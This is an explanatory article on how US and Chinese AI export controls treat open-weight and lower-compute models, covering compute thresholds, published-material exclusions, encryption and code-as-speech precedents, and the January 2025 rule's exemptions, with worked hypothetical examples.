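# Exemptions for open-weight and low-capability models in AI export controls

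## What do AI export controls cover, and what does it mean to exempt a model?

An export control is a law that requires government permission to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. States have long applied such laws to weapons and to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The United States extended them to the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) in October 2022 and to AI models in January 2025. China proposed controls on models in October 2026. Both governments wrote exemptions for models that the public can already download, and both set a threshold below which they considered a model too weak to need control. An exemption here means any rule that lets a model be exported without an individual licence.

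### Exports and licences

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, the law authorises the department to keep a Commerce Control List and to require licences for the items on it. Each entry on the list has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). A licence permits a particular export. The company names the item and the recipient in its application, and officials grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. China sorts technology into three classes. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide from the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, exporters of free technology only have to register their contracts, exporters of restricted technology need a licence, and prohibited technology may not be exported.

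BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, defines "export" to include any transmission out of the United States, so emailing a file counts. Sending the item on from one foreign country to another is a re-export. A change of user or use within a foreign country is an in-country transfer, which can also need a US licence. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) explains that, under the January 2025 rule, a Chinese company would have needed a US licence to transfer its own model to another Chinese company inside China if it had trained the model on chips subject to US controls.

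An export can also take place within the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a colleague who is a foreign national without permanent residence, US law treats this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's country. Conversely, storing an unclassified file on a server abroad is not an export if the company encrypts it end to end to an approved standard and does not intentionally store it in an arms-embargoed country such as China. Giving someone the key, knowing that it will open a controlled file, requires the same authorisation as giving them the file.

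### What there is to export in a model

An AI model consists of an architecture (the design of a long calculation) and weights (the numbers used in that calculation). Before training, the model's outputs are close to meaningless. During training, developers run large quantities of data through the model while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The US rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), explains that it controls weights but not most code because architectures and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer, whereas producing new weights requires another expensive training run.

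Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that went into the weights. Engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb, six operations for every weight and every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens. The figure to remember is 10^26 operations, which served as the control line in the January 2025 rule and reappears in the Chinese draft as one of several alternative tests. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a task, usually with far less data. It requires access to the weights, or a developer willing to do it on the customer's behalf.

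People abroad can download an open-weight model's weights, run them on their own machines and fine-tune them, within the terms of the licence. Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that they do not necessarily get the training data. With a closed-weight model, they normally send requests to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API) and receive answers, while the weights stay on those servers. The developer can monitor the traffic, refuse a request or close the account.

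Whether API use is an export at all is unsettled. As Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, users abroad gain access to a capability, but the technology itself stays in the United States. BIS's older guidance on cloud computing suggested that this is not an export. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took the opposite position on two models from the American developer Anthropic, a step that Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls novel.

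China's Ministry of Commerce has chosen a different test. Its spokesperson told Xinhua reporters 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, that an export occurs when restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count, but using it through an API, a website or an app would not. A German firm that queries a model over the internet might therefore be receiving an export under the reasoning of the American letter, but not under the Chinese draft. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) contrasts a model with a gallium ingot, whose export is easy to define, and suggests that the ministry is still testing how to classify AI exports.

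### Four positions

A model can stand in one of four positions towards an export regime:

- It is outside the regime, because its developer has published it. Lawyers call this an exclusion.
- It is inside the regime but below the control line, so no entry on the list requires a licence.
- It is above the line, and a general authorisation covers the export. This is a standing permission for a whole category of exports on stated conditions; US law calls its versions License Exceptions.
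- It is above the line and needs an individual licence.

An imaginary model, Heron, can pass through all of them. Suppose a company in Seattle trains Heron, which has 500 billion weights, on 20 trillion tokens. The training takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 6 × 10^25, operations. The US list has had no entry for model weights since November 2026, so suppose also that Congress or BIS restores one with a threshold of 10^26 operations and again excludes published weights.

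While the company keeps Heron's weights private, the model is "subject to the EAR" but falls below the control threshold. BIS has jurisdiction over it, but the company can send the weights to an ordinary customer in Chile without applying for a licence. BIS warns readers not to confuse jurisdiction with a licence requirement. Jurisdiction still matters because one section of the EAR lets BIS write to a single company and require a licence for any item subject to the regulations, if it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries of concern. A model below the threshold is exempt until the company receives such an "is-informed letter". Mondaq reports that the Commerce Department cited this power in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

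The company now trains Heron further, using another 5 × 10^25 operations. The January 2025 rule counted later training, including fine-tuning, towards the total, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. By that count, Heron's total is now 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold, so the next delivery to Chile needs an individual licence. Officials could refuse it after considering the factors BIS named in 2025: how sensitive the destination is, how well the model performs and what security the recipient has agreed to.

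Suppose a hospital group in Norway asks for the same weights, and the regime contains a general authorisation for close allies. The authorisation requires the recipient to guard the weights to a set standard and the exporter to report the delivery. The company checks the conditions itself and sends the weights without an official reviewing the case first. If it has misread a condition, it has made an unlicensed export. The Chinese draft has a similar mechanism, the automatic licence, but there the exporter must apply and receives the licence more or less on filing.

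Finally, the company posts Heron on a public website for anyone to copy and pass on. Under the EAR, software or technology is published once the public can have it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and published material is no longer subject to the regulations, with a few exceptions such as some encryption software. The buyer in Chile can now download Heron without an export licence, although its weights and capabilities are the same as the day before, when exporting them required one. The exclusion depends on public availability, regardless of how capable or dangerous the model is, and might not apply if a licence agreement forbids users to pass the weights on.

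Regimes can also have different rules for publishing technology and for technology that is already public. According to 谢 and 黄, the Chinese draft does not control technology that is already public, but a company that wants to open-source a restricted model would first need to obtain the automatic licence.

### Why models are harder to control than goods

Limits on quantity, a standard instrument for chips, mean little for a model, because copying it costs almost nothing and the first recipient can supply everyone else. A machine tool, by contrast, takes months to build, and each one exported has to cross a border. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, that is 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard disk.

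This means nobody can take back a public release. Reddie says open-weight models had been exempt from the American licence requirement because there is no practical way to contain their spread after publication. A developer can, however, shut off access to a closed-weight model. Anthropic received its order at 5:21 in the afternoon of 12 June 2026 and announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was switching off both models for all customers. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* contrasts these models with the leading Chinese ones, which people can download and host anywhere.

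Reddie also suggests that cloud access to a model may be harder to regulate than software, and software harder than physical goods. The Anthropic case is evidence against this for complete shutdowns, since one company could end all access within hours. Selective control is harder. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so Americans lost the models too.

Regulators also cannot determine a model's abilities by inspecting its weights. BIS can rate a chip from its design, using total processing performance. But two files of weights may have the same size and format even if one developer used a hundred times more compute, and the files might not show the difference. Somebody has to run the model to find out what it can do. The British and American government testing bodies did this for Kimi K3 and published a preliminary assessment on 23 July 2026, four days before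 the developer's promised deadline for releasing the full weights. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the testers gave the model 41 tasks in exploiting real software flaws. It never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so in about twenty tasks on average. On a simulated company network that took 32 steps to control fully, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the takeover in one of ten attempts. The overall cyber score had a wide margin of error because it rested on a single benchmark. The testers had also turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison does not show how those models perform for customers.

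### Timeline

- **7 October 2022.** BIS released its first controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, as BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records.
- **15 January 2025.** BIS published the rule that created ECCN 4E091, the first American control on model weights.
- **13 May 2025.** The Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce that rule and planned to rescind it, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026).
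- **12 June 2026.** The department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- **16 October 2026.** China's Ministry of Commerce, 商务部 (2026), and the science ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, invited comments until 15 November and required exporters to register such exports from that day on.
- **19 November 2026.** A new American rule on remote access to chips, which BIS (2026) had announced four days earlier, took effect and formally removed most of the January 2025 rule, including ECCN 4E091, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports.

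## Why do export regimes usually leave published material alone?

The rule that would exempt Heron once its developer posted it online is much older than AI. Export regimes leave published material alone partly so that scientists can exchange results, and partly because a licence requirement does little to restrict something anyone abroad can already read. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a constitutional reason, which is that the American rule implements the free-speech value of open access to information. But officials wrote the rule for papers, books and ordinary software, and it fits model weights imperfectly.

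### The American test

Section 734.7 of the EAR, reproduced in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, treats unclassified technology and software as published if the public can get them and whoever gets them is free to pass them on.

The section's examples of published material include a subscription open to anyone, an open library, unlimited distribution at a public conference, and a posting on a public website. Material that is sold can still qualify, such as a magazine that anyone can buy. An author may also send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a foreign co-author or journal editor, as long as the author intends it to become public if the journal accepts it.

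Section 734.8, on fundamental research, protects work that has not yet been published. Technology or software that arises from research is outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions on doing so. *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, an older set of official questions and answers, explains that where the researcher works does not matter, but whether an employer or sponsor limits publication does. A university group that trains a model in order to release it could probably share unfinished weights with a foreign student, but a company that plans to keep its weights private could not rely on this section.

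### The Wassenaar notes

Many other countries take their control lists from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some forty states on arms and dual-use exports. The members negotiate common lists and then apply them through national law. Two notes at the front of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) do the work of section 734.7:

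- **General Technology Note.** This note frees technology that is "in the public domain", along with "basic scientific research" and whatever little information a patent application requires.
- **General Software Note.** The lists do not control software "in the public domain". They also leave out software that shops sell from stock to anyone, if buyers can install it without much help from the supplier.

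"In the public domain" here means "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination", which is almost the American definition. A note adds that copyright restrictions do not take an item out of the public domain, so its copyright need not have expired.

Wassenaar's research exclusion is narrower than the American one. It covers work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective", whereas the American exclusion depends on the intention to publish. A university project to build a better coding model, with all its results intended for release, could qualify for the American exclusion but not for Wassenaar's until the results were released.

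The European Union's *EU list of dual use items* (2025) contains the same notes, and its *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) lists no changes to them. Other states have adapted the text. In the American version, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations, mass-market software remains subject to the regime but can be exported to all but a few embargoed countries under a general authorisation, License Exception TSU. An old notice from the GNU Project, a free-software group, mentions reports that Australia had changed the definition of "public domain" to keep controls on free encryption software.

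China is not a member of the arrangement. inno3's *Articulation of export control regulations (FR/EU/USA/CH)* (2026), an overview by a French open-source consultancy, found no notion of public availability in China's 2020 export control law or its 2024 dual-use regulations. The October 2026 draft, however, excludes technology that is already public.

### Do model weights count as published?

Regulators first have to decide whether weights are technology or software. The January 2025 rule classified them as technology, denoted by the E in 4E091. This hardly matters for a free release, because both Wassenaar notes exempt anything in the public domain. It would matter to a developer who sold weights at retail, because the retail exemption covers only software.

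Model weights are clearly published when anyone can download them for free under a licence that allows copying and redistribution. This holds even if the developer keeps the training data and training code private, because the test applies to each item separately. The unreleased code stays subject to the EAR. Section 734.7 does not require published code to be complete and operable, although inno3 reads the American exclusion that way. The stricter reading would matter in practice only for someone who posted weights without the architecture needed to run them.

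Gated downloads are less certain to count as published. A website that lets in everyone who registers and accepts its terms resembles the subscription in the regulation's list of examples. If the developer chooses who may have the weights, the public does not have access. Meta released its first LLaMA model that way in February 2023, to researchers who applied. Even light gating could be a problem on inno3's reading, since inno3 describes published code as code with no prior access controls.

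Licence terms raise the most awkward question. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, says open-weight licences may limit commercial use, forbid certain uses, cap volume, require users to credit the developer, and ban using the model to train a competitor. The test is about dissemination, not use, and none of these terms necessarily stops a user from passing the file on. A licence that forbids copying to third parties plainly fails the test. One that bars certain people, such as the residents of a named country, probably fails too, because those who download the model are not allowed to share it with everyone.

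Lawyers' accounts differ on whether licence terms matter. The law firm WilmerHale reports that the January 2025 control, which borrowed the section 734.7 test, would have left out many open-weight models "depending on the terms of their license". Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* treats weights "freely available to the public" as uncontrolled and adds no such caveat. inno3 lists the absence of usage restrictions among the European criteria, and many of the licences Cooley describes would fail that criterion. The Wassenaar wording supports the more lenient view, as does a provision in BIS's encryption rules under which source code remains publicly available even if its owner charges a royalty on commercial products made with it. But that provision covers only encryption, and a cautious exporter would still want BIS's opinion on a custom licence.

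The Wassenaar note lets material qualify for the exclusion despite copyright restrictions, but it does not mention contractual ones. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a legal paper on model licences, argues that copyright may not protect weights at all, because an algorithm produces them without direct human authorship and they are largely functional. A developer's terms would then bind users only by contract, and one with no copyright in its weights could have a weaker claim to the exclusion than one with full copyright.

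Software can be widely used without being published. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that section 734.7 gave Anthropic a "plausible out" from the June 2026 order because it exempts widely disseminated software. This seems wrong for weights that stay on the developer's servers. The essay itself points out that people who send prompts to Fable never see the weights, so they cannot pass them on.

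### Encryption: from munition to download

The main precedent for exempting powerful software from export controls is encryption. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it, even as software, required a State Department licence. The rules treated printed matter differently. inno3 recounts how Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, had MIT Press publish its source code as a book in 1995. Another programmer, Adam Back, boarded a plane wearing a T-shirt printed with an encryption algorithm and a warning that the shirt was a munition.

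Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish the code for Snuffle, an encryption algorithm he had written, and a paper describing it. Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the State Department refused permission for both. Bernstein sued under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, and won.

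The appeal depended on the difference between source code, which programmers write in a language people can read, and object code, which a compiler produces from it for machines. In 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that encryption source code was expressive as cryptographers used it, because they relied on it to state ideas precisely and check one another's work. The dissenting judge called source code a building tool. Mark and Scher (2025) write in *Governing AI R&D* that the court rejected the idea that object code is speech, but the majority expressly gave no opinion on that because it had no evidence about how people used object code.

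The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The dispute ended before a new ruling, so the most famous decision for the view that "code is speech" is not binding precedent. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) has more legal weight. A professor wanted to post encryption source code that he had written to show how computers work, and the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court left the export rules in place and sent the case back to a lower court to weigh the government's interest against the burden on speech.

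By then the government had already loosened the rules. inno3 credits the two cases with forcing the change, but the new regulations came out in January 2000, before the Sixth Circuit ruled and after the Ninth Circuit had withdrawn its opinion. The threat of losing in court may well have helped. Software companies also helped, as they were losing sales to foreign competitors that faced no such limits.

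The present rules treat encryption in different ways depending on how a developer distributes it:

- **Public source code** leaves the EAR altogether. Until 2021 its publisher had to email BIS the web address; now this duty applies only to code with non-standard cryptography, meaning methods that no recognised standards body has adopted or approved and that nobody has otherwise published. Object code that the public can get is free too, if the matching source code meets these conditions.
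- **Mass-market products**, such as ordinary phones and browsers, need no licence for most destinations. For most of them the exporter decides alone whether the product qualifies, which the rules call self-classification.
- **Other commercial products** can usually travel under License Exception ENC, a general authorisation. For less sensitive products the exporter classifies the item and reports to BIS once a year. For more sensitive ones, such as certain network equipment, it must first send BIS a classification request and, for most customers, wait 30 days.

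American law is stricter than the Wassenaar list on published encryption software. The list's General Software Note exempts public-domain encryption software unconditionally, although its exemption for retail software does not cover encryption. Under section 734.7(b), published encryption software remains subject to the EAR until it meets BIS's criteria.

### Firearm files: published but still controlled

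In January 2020 BIS narrowed the exclusion for published material so that it could still control some computer files for making guns. In the 2018 Code of Federal Regulations, section 734.7 had a single exception, for encryption. BIS added paragraph (c) when the government moved many firearms from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. Under that paragraph, software or technology for producing certain firearms, or their frames or receivers, remains subject to the EAR even after somebody posts it online, if the file is "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool.

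This carve-out is narrow. An essay on gunsmithing can still count as published, and so can a design file that needs more work before a machine can use it. BIS kept control of files that people can use with little skill. Model weights are similar in this respect, because somebody with suitable hardware and a short, freely available program can run them without understanding the numbers in them.

The rules on encryption and firearm files show that publication exempts an item from control only where the regulator allows it. BIS could also exclude weights above some threshold from the exemption by amending its regulations, without a new act of Congress. Controlling published weights would be harder under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most American sanctions. Harvard Law Review points out that the Berman Amendment to that act bars controls on "informational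 materials", a limit that the EAR lack. The main outside limit on the EAR is the Constitution.

### Are weights speech?

If publishing weights is speech, requiring an export licence for it is a prior restraint, meaning the speaker needs official permission first. American courts view prior restraints with great suspicion.

Several groups take this position. Rozenshtein cites a 2024 comment to the government, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, which warned that export controls on publishing weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication of open models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented Bernstein, argued after the order against Anthropic that restricting access to AI models raises the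 same speech concerns as restricting encryption did. Its argument extends beyond publishing files to people's ability to use a model.

The most useful precedent for weights is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit presumed that the First Amendment covers source code and object code when one programmer uses either to communicate with another. Researchers who release weights so that colleagues can examine them could make a similar claim. But the court still upheld the ban on distributing the program, because Congress had aimed the ban at what the program did and not at any idea it conveyed.

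Rozenshtein rejects the general claim. He argues that a programmer can read a few lines of source code and see what they do, but not even a skilled engineer can read meaning in billions of weights, which serve mainly as instructions to a machine. He borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's answer to *Junger*, which is that handing someone a padlock isn't speech, even though the padlock is the best means of explaining how it works. Rozenshtein allows for exceptions, such as when someone releases weights to protest regulation, or when a restriction stops people from using a model at all, which he compares to banning a video game. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also conclude that weights should not have First Amendment protection. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the free-speech objection to a Californian AI safety bill "quite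 weak".

In February 2026 this side gained a ruling to cite, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. New Jersey had made it a crime to give unlicensed people in the state digital instructions for printing guns, and Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files, sued. Judge Krause (2026), writing for a unanimous Third Circuit panel, held that the First Amendment can cover computer code but not "purely functional code". Anyone who wants protection must show that the particular use of the code expresses or communicates ideas. She rejected the *Junger* court's comparison of code to a musical score, because playing music is always expressive and running a program often is not. She thought code was more like an aeronautical chart, which conveys information but which courts have treated as a tool.

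The opinion did not mention model weights or settle whether the gun files were speech. The company's files ranged from plain text to printable designs, and its complaint did not explain what each kind expressed. The company declined the lower court's invitation to add those facts. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reads the decision as improving technology companies' chances, because the court accepted that some code is protected. The Third Circuit refused a rehearing in April, according to *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (Knapp, 2026). In an August petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) argued that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code.

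Commentators sometimes make this case law sound more settled than it is. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, writes that the debates after the encryption suits established that governments can control intangible code. *Junger* and *Corley* both applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law can stand if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burdens no more speech than it needs to. *The Open Weight Paradox* nevertheless claims that courts have consistently treated code as protected speech and applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass.

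A well-drafted control on publishing weights would therefore have a good chance of surviving a court challenge. The government would argue that it is regulating what a model can do, such as break into computers, and not any message in the weights. Courts also tend to defer to the government on national security, and Cremean (2026) expects them to uphold the decisions of export-control agencies. The control would be more vulnerable if it covered weak models or left researchers with no lawful way to share their work. A university lab that published a small model alongside a paper would be a much better plaintiff than a company releasing a commercial product.

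Research papers have stronger legal protection than model weights. Mark and Scher think a licensing scheme for model releases would probably hold up in court even if the First Amendment applied, as long as Congress authorised it and developers could challenge decisions. They argue that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, which the US government could justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. On their analysis, the government could probably stop a company from posting its weights but not from publishing a paper on how it trained them.

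## How did the US rule of January 2025 exempt open-weight and weaker models?

When BIS wrote its first rule on AI models in January 2025, it chose to exempt every model whose weights were published, however much compute had gone into it. It also exempted models built on published weights, closed models weaker than the best published one, and exports to companies based in allied countries, and it did not restrict API access. BIS never enforced the rule and repealed it in November 2026.

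### What ECCN 4E091 controlled

The new entry on the control list covered the "parameters", or weights, of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. The count excluded collecting and preparing data. BIS also explained the usual rule of thumb that training takes six operations per weight for each piece of training data. Computing the model's answer takes two, and working out how to adjust the weight takes four.

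The rule could require developers to count extra operations if they trained on synthetic data, meaning text that another model has written. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the generating model's weights were private, the developer also had to add the operations used to train that model. Suppose a company trains a small private model with 10^25 operations and uses a fifth of them on text from a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 to train. The small model's official total is then slightly over 2.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. If the text came from an open-weight model instead, the company would add only the operations used to generate it.

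BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because models below it were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would not have worked. Government experts expected models at the threshold to make it significantly easier to threaten national security, for example by developing weapons or attacking computer systems. BIS called compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

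Exporting controlled weights to any destination required a licence. Officials would presume denial unless the recipient and its ultimate parent company were both headquartered in one of 19 listed destinations, including the United States. BIS argued that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent access to all of a model's capabilities.

The rule was stricter on weights than on chips. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) describes how it sorted countries into 19 low-risk destinations, 25 embargoed ones and a middle tier that could buy chips up to a limit. Weights had no middle tier, so a company based in Poland or India faced the same presumption of denial as one based in China.

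BIS used a foreign direct product rule to claim authority over weights that foreign developers had trained on chips subject to US controls. Fine-tuning the finished model on other chips did not take its weights outside the rule. BIS reasoned that nobody could train at this scale without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers were using ones made with American technology. But the rule covered only weights that met the definition in ECCN 4E091, which excluded published weights. Weights published by a foreign developer were therefore exempt, as were those published by an American one.

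BIS also warned American cloud companies that if they trained a controlled model for the US subsidiary of a company based outside the listed destinations, there was a substantial risk that the weights would end up with the foreign parent. The cloud company was supposed to ask about the customer's plans and could be liable for aiding a violation if the weights were exported without a licence.

### Published weights

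Note 1 to the entry excluded any parameters "published" under the general test in section 734.7, with no upper limit on compute. A separate set of conditions for approved data centres abroad also stated that nothing in them prevented the intentional publication of weights, data or code.

BIS gave practical reasons for this and did not invoke free speech. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also judged the best open-weight models to be weaker than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less compute and partly because closed developers kept their better techniques secret. It concluded that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks "for now". BIS said small research groups could study the safety of open models and build defences against cyberattacks, and small companies could build products, such as translation apps,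 that needed expertise the large developers lacked. Governments and independent researchers could also examine the models' risks for themselves.

The exclusion made little difference when BIS wrote it, because if no published model had reached 10^26 operations, none would have needed a licence anyway. But Note 1 would also have excluded a future open-weight model trained with, say, 10^27 operations. That case is harder because the argument about small companies and researchers would still apply, but the argument that open models are comparatively weak might not. To address this, BIS promised that the government would keep monitoring the risks of open-weight models and consider what to do if those risks grew, but it did not commit to any trigger for changing the rule.

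### Models built on published weights

People who download a model often train it further and keep the new weights private. If the original model was close to the rule's compute threshold, even a little fine-tuning could push the total training compute over it, and the user would need a licence to send the modified model to a foreign branch. BIS wanted to avoid this because it regarded fine-tuning of open models as mostly beneficial.

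Note 1 also excluded models derived from published weights if the additional training used no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the figure defined in Note 2, whichever was higher. The Note 2 figure is roughly the compute needed to match the best published model. BIS's introduction to the rule gives the fixed amount as 2 × 10^25, but the regulation sets it at 2.5 × 10^25, a quarter of 10^26.

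An imaginary open-weight model, Wren, took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. If Wren is the best published model and the Note 2 figure is also 9 × 10^25, the fixed amount of 2.5 × 10^25 sets the limit because it is higher than a quarter of that figure, 2.25 × 10^25.

A company in Texas downloads Wren and trains it with another 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The total, 1.05 × 10^26, is above the threshold, but the added training is within the limit, so the company can send its private version abroad without a licence.

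It then adds another 3 × 10^25 operations, which brings the total to 1.35 × 10^26 and the added training to 4.5 × 10^25. The exclusion no longer applies, so the next export needs a licence. Publishing the intermediate version would not have helped, since the second round of training exceeds the limit by itself. The company could still avoid the licence by publishing the final version.

The limit on added training mattered only for models whose total training reached 10^26 operations. Someone who started from a published model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could double that amount without needing Note 1.

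### Closed models weaker than the best published one

Note 2 excluded any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to train one as capable as the most advanced published model, so the control threshold changed as published models advanced. BIS explained that anyone who wanted to misuse AI could download the best open-weight model, and so would have no reason to steal or divert a weaker closed one. The exclusion also reduced the rule's burden on closed developers, who would otherwise have needed licences to export models that competed with free ones.

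With Note 2, the line for a closed model was whichever was higher, 10^26 or the Note 2 figure. If *T* is the total number of training operations and *M* is the Note 2 figure, ECCN 4E091 controlled a model with private weights when

$$T \geq \max(10^{26},\; M)$$

For a model built on published weights there was a second condition. It was controlled only if the added training *A* also exceeded its own limit:

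$$A > \max(2.5 \times 10^{25},\; 0.25M)$$

Suppose someone now publishes Osprey, an open-weight model so capable that *M* rises from 9 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26. ECCN 4E091 then no longer covers any closed model trained with fewer than 3 × 10^26 operations, regardless of where its developer is or whether the developer was involved with Osprey. Heron, the closed model from the first section, is therefore no longer covered, because it had reached only 1.1 × 10^26. The limit on added training also rises, to 7.5 × 10^25.

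| Model with private weights | Total operations | Added to published weights | Before Osprey (*M* = 9 × 10^25) | After Osprey (*M* = 3 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wren, first modification | 1.05 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Excluded | Excluded |
| Wren, second modification | 1.35 × 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^25 | Licence needed | Excluded |
| Heron | 1.1 × 10^26 | None | Licence needed | Excluded |
| A larger closed model | 3.1 × 10^26 | None | Licence needed | Licence needed |
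| Osprey, modified | 3.7 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^25 | Did not exist | Excluded |

The last two rows show an odd result, because the exempt model could easily be stronger than the one that needs a licence. If Osprey took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, a company could add 7 × 10^25 more, keep the weights private and export them freely. Another company that trained a smaller model from scratch, with 3.1 × 10^26 operations, would need a licence. BIS's reasoning for Note 2 does not cover the modified Osprey, because it is better than anything the public can download.

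Excluded closed models were still subject to the EAR, so the rules on embargoed countries and forbidden uses still applied to them.

### How many operations does a model "need"?

One developer may need three times as much compute as another to reach the same level, so Note 2 had to specify whose efficiency counted. It referred to the number of operations needed "based on the most efficient 'published' methods". This qualification appears only in the Note. BIS also described the exclusion in its introduction and in the sections on classification requests and licensing policy, but left the qualification out.

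Under the Note's wording, the compute that Osprey's developer actually used does not matter. If the developer used 6 × 10^26 operations on a model that others could have matched with 3 × 10^26 by following the best published research, the figure is 3 × 10^26. This makes sense, because otherwise a developer could raise the line for everyone by wasting compute.

Suppose instead that the developer had secret techniques and needed only 5 × 10^25 operations. If it releases the weights but not the techniques, matching the model with the best published methods would still take 3 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold rises to that level. This also makes sense, because the capability is now available to everyone.

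But the exemption would be narrower if the developer released the techniques together with the weights. The most efficient published methods would then need only 5 × 10^25 operations to match Osprey, so the threshold would stay at 10^26. A rival's closed model that took 2 × 10^26 operations with older methods would still need a licence even if it was clearly worse than Osprey, although BIS wanted to exempt exactly such models.

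Note 2 also states, to give exporters certainty, that the number of operations needed "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". This might have reduced the problem. Once the figure had reached 3 × 10^26, a later research paper could not have brought it down. On this reading, the figure would rise and stay up if the weights came out a month before the paper, but it might never rise if both came out on the same day.

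Note 2 was also wrong in the other direction. A closed developer with excellent secret techniques might use 2.5 × 10^26 operations to train a model far better than Osprey, and Note 2 would exclude it because its compute is below 3 × 10^26. BIS knew that closed developers got more capability from the same compute, since it had used this fact to argue that open-weight models were less of a concern. But the figure in Note 2 was based on published methods, so it underestimated what the best closed developers could do with a given amount of compute.

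BIS's introduction to the rule described the exclusion as covering closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", but the regulation compared compute instead of power. This was more practical for developers, who set a compute budget before training starts and can plan around a number. Comparing test results would have fitted the purpose better, but developers would not have known whether they needed a licence until the end of training.

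### Who decided whether a model was exempt?

An exporter had two ways to establish that Note 2 covered its model. It could classify the model itself, relying on guidance from BIS or on a technical opinion from the Energy Department and the US AI Safety Institute, a model-testing body within the Commerce Department. Or it could send BIS a classification request.

The Note allowed exporters to rely on opinions from the institute or the Energy Department "should such opinions have been published", but neither body had to issue one. Without an opinion or guidance from BIS, a company would have had no official figure to compare its own compute with and would have had to make a classification request, which is slower. This still differs from applying for a licence because it concerns whether the control applies to the model at all, so the buyer's identity does not matter.

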